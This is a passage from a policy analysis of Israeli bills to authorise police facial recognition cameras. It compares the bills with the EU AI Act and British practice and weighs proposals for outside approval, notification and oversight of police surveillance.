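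Leaks and misuse also remain a problem however good the software gets. The Authority worried that criminals and hostile states might steal the data. Insiders can also misuse their access, as the Hawk Eye investigator did when he looked up a used car for his sister. The British inspectors found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

The objection to untargeted searches applies mainly to stored footage. The Authority noted that the 2021 memorandum would let the police, without a court order, use location data on people who were not suspects when the camera filmed them. Only the Shin Bet had a comparable power, for narrow security purposes. The Authority also asked the government to remove "patterns of crime" investigations from the permitted purposes, because the phrase was vague enough to cover general intelligence on innocent people. That category later accounted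 for most uses of Hawk Eye, so the Authority's concern seems justified.

### Whether the West is banning it

Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane wrote in 2022 of "a clear trend in the Western world" to prohibit police from using facial recognition. They had some basis for this. San Francisco had banned its use by city agencies in 2019, and the Israeli lawyer Rivki Dvash counted 16 more cities in slides from November 2022. The European Union was drafting its AI Act.

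The draft already had large exceptions, which the Authority listed in its comments, and the final Act kept them in modified form. Police in the EU may not use live facial recognition in public except to:

- look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking
- prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety
- find suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years

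A national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it, normally in advance. The Act allows later searches of recorded footage but classifies them as high-risk. It bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime purely from profiling or personality traits. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, but not by the police.

In 2021 the Authority knew of no European country other than Britain that used live facial recognition in public. British police have since expanded its use, without a comprehensive law. *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police made 173 arrests during a six-month pilot in Croydon, in which over 470,000 people passed the cameras, and plan to put fixed cameras in London's West End by the end of 2026. Cambridgeshire's force scanned 56,000 faces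 when it first used the technology, according to Elworthy's *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (2026). In the United States, about a tenth of police departments use facial recognition.

The claim of a trend towards prohibition was too strong in 2022 and is weaker now. Gil Gan-Mor, the critic of the Israeli cameras whom Shomrim interviewed, thinks police forces worldwide are moving towards mass facial recognition networks. The EU's rules support the more modest argument that police should not be able to approve their own use of live identification. Britain is a poor model for Israel by Cahane's standards, because he objects to police acquiring a technology first and getting a law for it later.

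### The ministers' case

The Israeli ministers who supported the bills talked mostly about crime and terrorism. In the 2022 committee debate, Gideon Sa'ar, then justice minister, said he took the invasion of privacy "with a grain of salt" when it came to fighting terrorism, and added, "It's a public space," according to Biometric Update's *Draft bill allows Israeli police access to face biometrics from public CCTV*. The following year, Levin and Ben Gvir proposed their bill during a steep rise in killings in Arab communities and presented it as a way to fight that violence. The Forward's *Israeli government pushes bill for facial recognition surveillance cameras in public spaces* reports that the police argued the cameras would let them track suspects' locations.

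Sa'ar's point about public space has some intuitive appeal, since anyone in a street can see the faces of the people in it, and a police officer can recognise one of them without a warrant. The Authority had already answered this argument, calling the move to automatic surveillance a watershed that went far beyond an improvement in manual surveillance. An officer can follow a few people and will forget most of what he sees, while an automatic system can record everyone and keep all the records. People who expect to be seen in public don't expect the state to keep a list of everywhere they have been.

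The argument that facial recognition could help solve killings in Arab towns is harder to dismiss. Failing to solve these murders is also a kind of discrimination, and residents might reasonably accept some surveillance in return for more arrests. Croydon's 173 arrests suggest that live cameras can find wanted people. They are less useful when the police have not yet identified the killer. In those cases, the police would probably search later, using a poor image and a stored record of everyone nearby. Residents of those towns would also bear most of the false matches and surveillance.

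Pnina Tamano-Shata, the Ethiopian-born immigration minister, was the only committee member to vote against the 2022 memorandum. She warned that police would over-police certain populations if they could easily place cameras in any neighbourhood, and that the technology had proven problems with dark-skinned people. The British tests support her point about the technology for the older software, and partly for the newer. The Authority and the National Cyber Directorate also opposed the memorandum. Ravia and Hammer note that the directorate worried that errors might lead officials to harass innocent people. The committee approved the memorandum anyway, law.co.il reported.

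Tamano-Shata wanted either a special committee or a requirement for court orders, not a complete ban. The Authority proposed that someone outside the police, such as a retired judge or a public committee, should decide where cameras go, and that the police should report to the Knesset every year on how they used the data. Under either proposal, detectives could still look for a murder suspect, but they would have to convince someone who doesn't work for the police that the search justified the harm to everyone else.

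## What the camera bills allow and who would check the police

The demand for outside approval was one of several complaints about the 2022 memorandum. Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane also found that it did not specify when the police could use facial recognition, on whom and for what purpose. Later bills fixed only some of these faults.

### The objections to the text

Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane first object that the government offered no concrete facts to show that the police needed facial recognition or that it would work, and that it ignored scientists' efforts to deal with the technology's known biases. The lack of evidence is also a legal problem, because the Basic Law permits an infringement of privacy only as far as necessary, and nobody can judge that without knowing what the cameras would add to existing methods.

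The memorandum also sorted data into three classes: faces identified in real time, data not identified in real time but used for "biometric" purposes, and data not identified in real time and used for other purposes. Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane thought this division reflected a poor understanding of how the systems work. The problem is probably that an image's class depends on what the police have done with it so far. Ordinary footage of a passer-by becomes biometric data as soon as an officer runs it through the software, so weak rules for ordinary footage undermine strict rules for biometric data.

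The grounds for installing cameras were unclear too. The police could use them against serious crimes, defined as offences punishable by more than seven years in prison and any listed in a fourth appendix. But the memorandum had no fourth appendix, so readers could not tell which lesser offences would count. The police could also use the cameras to enforce restraining orders and bans on entering public places. Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane thought this power might extend to putting down demonstrations.

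The memorandum also did not distinguish between crime prevention, investigation, research and predictive policing. A detective tracing one robber and an analyst trying to predict the next robbery need very different amounts of data about innocent people.

Finally, they considered the oversight inadequate for such sensitive data. law.co.il reports that the police could have passed camera data to the Shin Bet, the Military Intelligence Directorate and other public bodies. According to JNS's *Israeli government backs police use of facial-recognition cameras*, the Shin Bet would not have needed a court order to use the data.

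### The secret additions clause

The 2021 memorandum went further and would have let the public security minister authorize the police to use other kinds of surveillance system without publishing what they were. ACRI's *"Surveillance Law" Memorandum* (2021) describes this as covert legislation, since neither the public nor the Knesset would have learned of the change. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *ITPI Comments on the draft bill to authorize law enforcement's use* objects that the minister could decide alone, with no supervision or monitoring. The institute wanted a separate law for each technology, a risk assessment before the police adopted it and a court order before they used it.

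The clause is an extreme case of what Cahane later called second-order future-proofing. It required only one minister's approval, whereas even the Shin Bet memorandum required the approval of several ministers and a Knesset subcommittee. It would also have met the demand for statutory authorization only in form, because citizens cannot check whether the police have permission to use a system if that permission is secret.

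### What the later bills changed

The table compares the 2023 government bill with the three private bills of 2025. Cahane has not written about any of them, so the comparison with his objections is an inference.

| | Government bill, 2023 | General bill, P/5646/25 | Sports bills, P/5660/25 and P/5773/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Serious crime, serious harm, missing people, entry bans | Felonies and other dangerous offences, serious harm, missing people, entry bans | Entry bans and violence at sports events |
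| Approval | Police officer | Police officer to install a fixed camera, "approving authority" to operate it; no court | Same as general bill |
| Duration | Six months, extendable by six, for roads into a high-risk area | Three months at a time, with no final limit | Same, but the law expires after two years |
| Deletion | After 72 hours for faces not identified live | After 72 hours for faces identified later | Same as general bill |
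| Shin Bet | Accounts of the bill do not mention it | Not named; "public bodies" can receive data | Not named; "public bodies" can receive data |
| Protests | Entry bans cover a "defined public place" | No exemption in the bill's own text | Outside the bills' purposes |
| Reporting | Annual, to the Knesset and attorney general | Adds the number of people identified; camera locations stay secret | Same as general bill |

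The 2023 bill was stricter in places. Biometric Update's *Proposal for Israeli police use of live public facial recognition* describes a requirement of a "high probability" of serious danger before the police could cover the roads into an area. Shwartz-Altshuler, speaking for herself, told Kabir that some of the corrections were laughable. The bill would limit biometric filming of demonstrations to a "defined public place" but did not define one. Haim Ravia, a privacy lawyer, told Kabir that any arrangement would be suspect with Ben Gvir as the minister in charge.

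Tzvika Fogel took his general bill of 2025 from the biometric part of an earlier government bill. He gave no figures on need or effectiveness. In his explanatory notes, he calls the cameras an efficient and effective tool for detecting crime, almost exactly the wording Ravia and Hammer quote from the notes to the 2023 bill. The missing appendix is no longer a problem, but only because Fogel extends the cameras' use to all felonies, which in Israel are offences punishable by more than three years in prison, and to lesser offences that might endanger someone.

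The bill also keeps the three classes of data, with one rule for faces identified live, another for faces identified later and a third for the remaining footage. The 72-hour limit applies only to biometric data from later identification. The video itself would fall under the storage rules of Amendment 40, so the police could apparently keep it for up to two years and extract the same face again after deleting the first result.

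The approval procedure covers fixed cameras, but the bill's new part on biometric systems sets no equivalent procedure for mobile ones. A camera on a patrol car can follow a crowd, so it arguably needs approval more than a fixed one does.

Fogel did answer some of the criticism. The police could put a person on a live watchlist only if they had specific information that this was necessary for one of the permitted purposes. This would make it harder to list people because of a general prediction, but it would not prevent the police from using stored footage to make predictions. The bill also requires attention to whether a system is reliable for people "from all populations", and provides for an opinion from the state's commissioner for biometric applications. Anyone who leaked or misused the data could go to prison for three years. New types of system would need regulations before the police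 could use them, which is a considerable improvement on the secret clause of 2021.

Of the camera bills, the first sports bill gives the best grounds for using cameras. A football club or the police can usually name the people banned from a stadium, so a camera at the gate has a clear purpose. But the bill also allows cameras for preventing violence at matches in general. Its drafters also seem to have copied the safeguards without adapting them, since an officer must review each fixed camera at least every three years, but the law would expire after two.

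### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these bills has become law. Shomrim reported in February 2026 that the law still did not allow police to use facial recognition. The outgoing Knesset passed a burst of laws before the 2026 election, and The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset legislative blitz* highlights four major ones, on the army, the judiciary, state benefits and press freedom.

The three private bills date from that Knesset, and there is no sign that any of them came to a vote. In Israel a bill that has not passed its first reading lapses at the end of the term, so supporters would have to introduce them again. That may be harder now, because the right-wing bloc lost the contest for Knesset speaker (Walla, 2026, *After the Loss of the Knesset Speakership*). The list of contentious bills in Ettinger (2026), *State Commission of Inquiry and a Freeze on Arrests of Deserters*, published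 on 25 November, does not include a bill on facial recognition.

If a member revives the general bill as a private one, it will skip a useful round of comments, because only a ministry has to publish a memorandum for comment. The 2021 text drew more than 5,600 responses, according to Kabir.

### "Acquire first and ask questions later"

The police have not waited for the Knesset to decide. Sweetland reports that Cahane complained at the Gothenburg workshop that they acquire AI surveillance tools before asking questions about them, amid "a lack of legal constraints". Hawk Eye clearly fits that complaint. Two later episodes are a better test of it, because by then the police knew that facial recognition was legally disputed.

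One is the camera network that Shomrim uncovered. When Hamas attacked the police station in Sderot on 7 October 2023, the police could not view its security cameras from elsewhere. They decided to connect the cameras at all their stations to one system, and published a tender for the equipment. Petitions against the tender brought affidavits and internal documents into court. These showed that the police had already joined 26 separate networks into a national one, which had 6,641 cameras by the end of 2024, and planned to add about 5,000 more. About 2,500 of the cameras were in Jerusalem and 500 elsewhere, while the rest apparently belonged to local authorities.

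The need to see inside a station under attack is a good reason to connect cameras, but it does not explain the specifications. The police wanted cameras that could recognise at least 30 people in one image, register faces and create "white" and "black" lists. They also preferred their existing software partly because it worked with facial recognition programs. The request for lists of faces is hard to dismiss as incidental, even though many modern cameras have such functions and a buyer might want equipment that will still be useful if the law changes.

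The documents show that the police were acquiring the capability without permission to use it, which supports the first half of Cahane's phrase. They do not show that the police had switched it on. A police spokesperson declined to comment on operational methods.

In July 2023, police representatives refused to tell the Knesset how many Hawk Eye cameras they had, saying that "ambiguity" helped deterrence. They later disclosed the size of the wider network in response to a petition about procurement. Supervision is weak when a committee has to wait for a dispute over a tender to learn such a basic fact.

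The other episode, the 2022 Pride march in Jerusalem, fits Cahane's description less well. The police asked to use live facial recognition there, but ACRI opposed the request, which failed because it was too broad. Biometric Update, citing *Haaretz*, reports that the police denied using facial recognition, but that the request showed they had the technology ready. They had apparently acquired it before a law authorised it, as Cahane would expect, but they asked before using it and accepted the refusal. The police sent thousands of officers instead, more than 7,000 people marched, and there were ten arrests.

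The march also provides a little evidence about outside approval. After the refusal, the police could still deploy thousands of officers, although that is expensive and they could not do it for every event. A narrower request, limited to a few people who had made threats, might have been easier to justify.

### Cahane's remedies

Cahane made most of his detailed proposals while writing about spyware. In *Israeli Police* (2022), he responded to reports that the police had hacked phones, which the police denied. He called for rules excluding unlawfully obtained evidence, a right for people to learn that the state had watched them, and stronger oversight. He also noted that there was no independent expert body that could both authorize the interception of communications in advance and review it afterwards.

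Cahane's case for an expert body rests partly on doubts about judges. Courts usually hear applications to search phones without the suspect present. Even where the police had a wiretap warrant, he thought it unclear whether the judge knew exactly how they would carry it out. A judge asked to approve a facial recognition camera could easily have the same problem, since a request might name a street and a suspect without mentioning the threshold for a match. A technical body could test the software and inspect the watchlists, so his proposal would also suit facial recognition well.

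Britain is about to try a version of it. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies.

A duty to notify people is harder to carry over from spyware to cameras. Spyware usually targets one person, whom the police can inform when the investigation is over. A camera may film 50,000 people in a day, and the police would have to identify the strangers among them to notify them, which would invade the privacy that notice is meant to protect. The police could still notify people they had put on a watchlist or searched for in stored footage, after a delay if notice might ruin an investigation. Signs near the cameras could inform everyone else. Eran Toch, an engineering professor at Tel Aviv University, criticized the 2023 bill for giving citizens no way to find out how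 the police had used their data. A right to ask would help people who suspect a false match, whom the police might never think to notify.

Excluding unlawfully obtained evidence would give the police a stronger reason to obey the law. Under Israel's Wiretap Law, courts exclude unlawfully obtained recordings by default. For most other evidence, Cahane explains, a defendant must prove that the police broke the law and that using the evidence would unduly harm the fairness of the trial. Extending the wiretap rule to cameras would reverse that burden. But a facial match is usually a lead to other evidence. If the cameras point officers to a man and they find heroin in his pocket, excluding the match would not exclude the heroin, because Israeli courts have so far rejected the American doctrine that excludes evidence derived from an unlawful search. The rule also wouldn't help people whom the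 police watch at a demonstration and never charge.

In a later set of proposals, from a July 2026 blog post on the Shin Bet, Cahane asks for transparency, reporting duties and oversight "with real teeth". He also wants an adversarial actor who could challenge an agency's interpretation of its own powers. These proposals apply to the police more directly than the spyware proposals, since he says that episodes like the unauthorized plate readers are likely to recur without such an actor.

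He does not specify who the actor should be, but it could be a lawyer with security clearance who argues against the police before a court or an expert body. The lawyer could read Hawk Eye's unpublished procedures and ask, for example, whether "patterns of crime" covers most of its searches. ACRI argues against the police from outside, but it cannot contest an interpretation it has never seen.

### The case for internal approval

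The bills' supporters could reply that the police already have enough checks. Under Fogel's bill, an officer would need a factual basis for installing a fixed camera and would have to consider privacy. Permission to operate it would expire after three months unless renewed. The Knesset would receive reports and could change the law in response. The attorney general also approved the constitutionality of the 2023 version. Internal approval is also fast. If someone has abducted a child, an officer can authorize a search for the kidnapper at two in the morning without waiting for a judge or a board of experts.

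Michael Birnhack, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, rejected this arrangement when he discussed the 2023 bill with Kabir. He said the whole process took place inside the police, with reports afterwards. He wanted the attorney general and a court to approve the use of the cameras in advance, and he wanted the reports to be much more detailed and to come every month instead of once a year.

The argument about speed justifies letting an officer act at once in an emergency and seek outside approval within a day or so, but not internal approval for a camera that will stay on a square for months. Annual reports are too slow for many of the cases that worry the critics. If the police had filmed the 2022 march with live facial recognition, a report the following year would have come too late for the people who stayed away. Fogel's bill would also keep reports on the cameras' locations, and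 any discussion of those reports, secret, so residents could not use them to argue that the police had singled out their neighbourhood.

Experience with Hawk Eye is a reason not to rely on officers alone, since the requirement to explain a search on a form had lapsed in practice by 2020. The Knesset has been willing to consider stricter rules for other police powers. Its *Special Powers to Combat Crime Organizations Bill* (2026), which the National Security Committee published in May, would let the police secretly search homes and computers, but only with an order from the president of a district court or another senior judge, who would have to weigh the harm to privacy. An order to search a computer would last no more than 30 days, and the minister would report to the Knesset every six months. The committee also planned to consider telling the targets afterwards, as Cahane had proposed for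 surveillance.

A secret search of someone's computer is more intrusive than a photograph of their face in the street, which may explain the difference. But such searches affect far fewer people, and the police must already suspect a serious crime. A judge could not approve every face that passes a camera, but could approve the location, the watchlist and the period of use. Under the bill, an officer would have to consider all three, so the procedure already depends on someone having time to do it.
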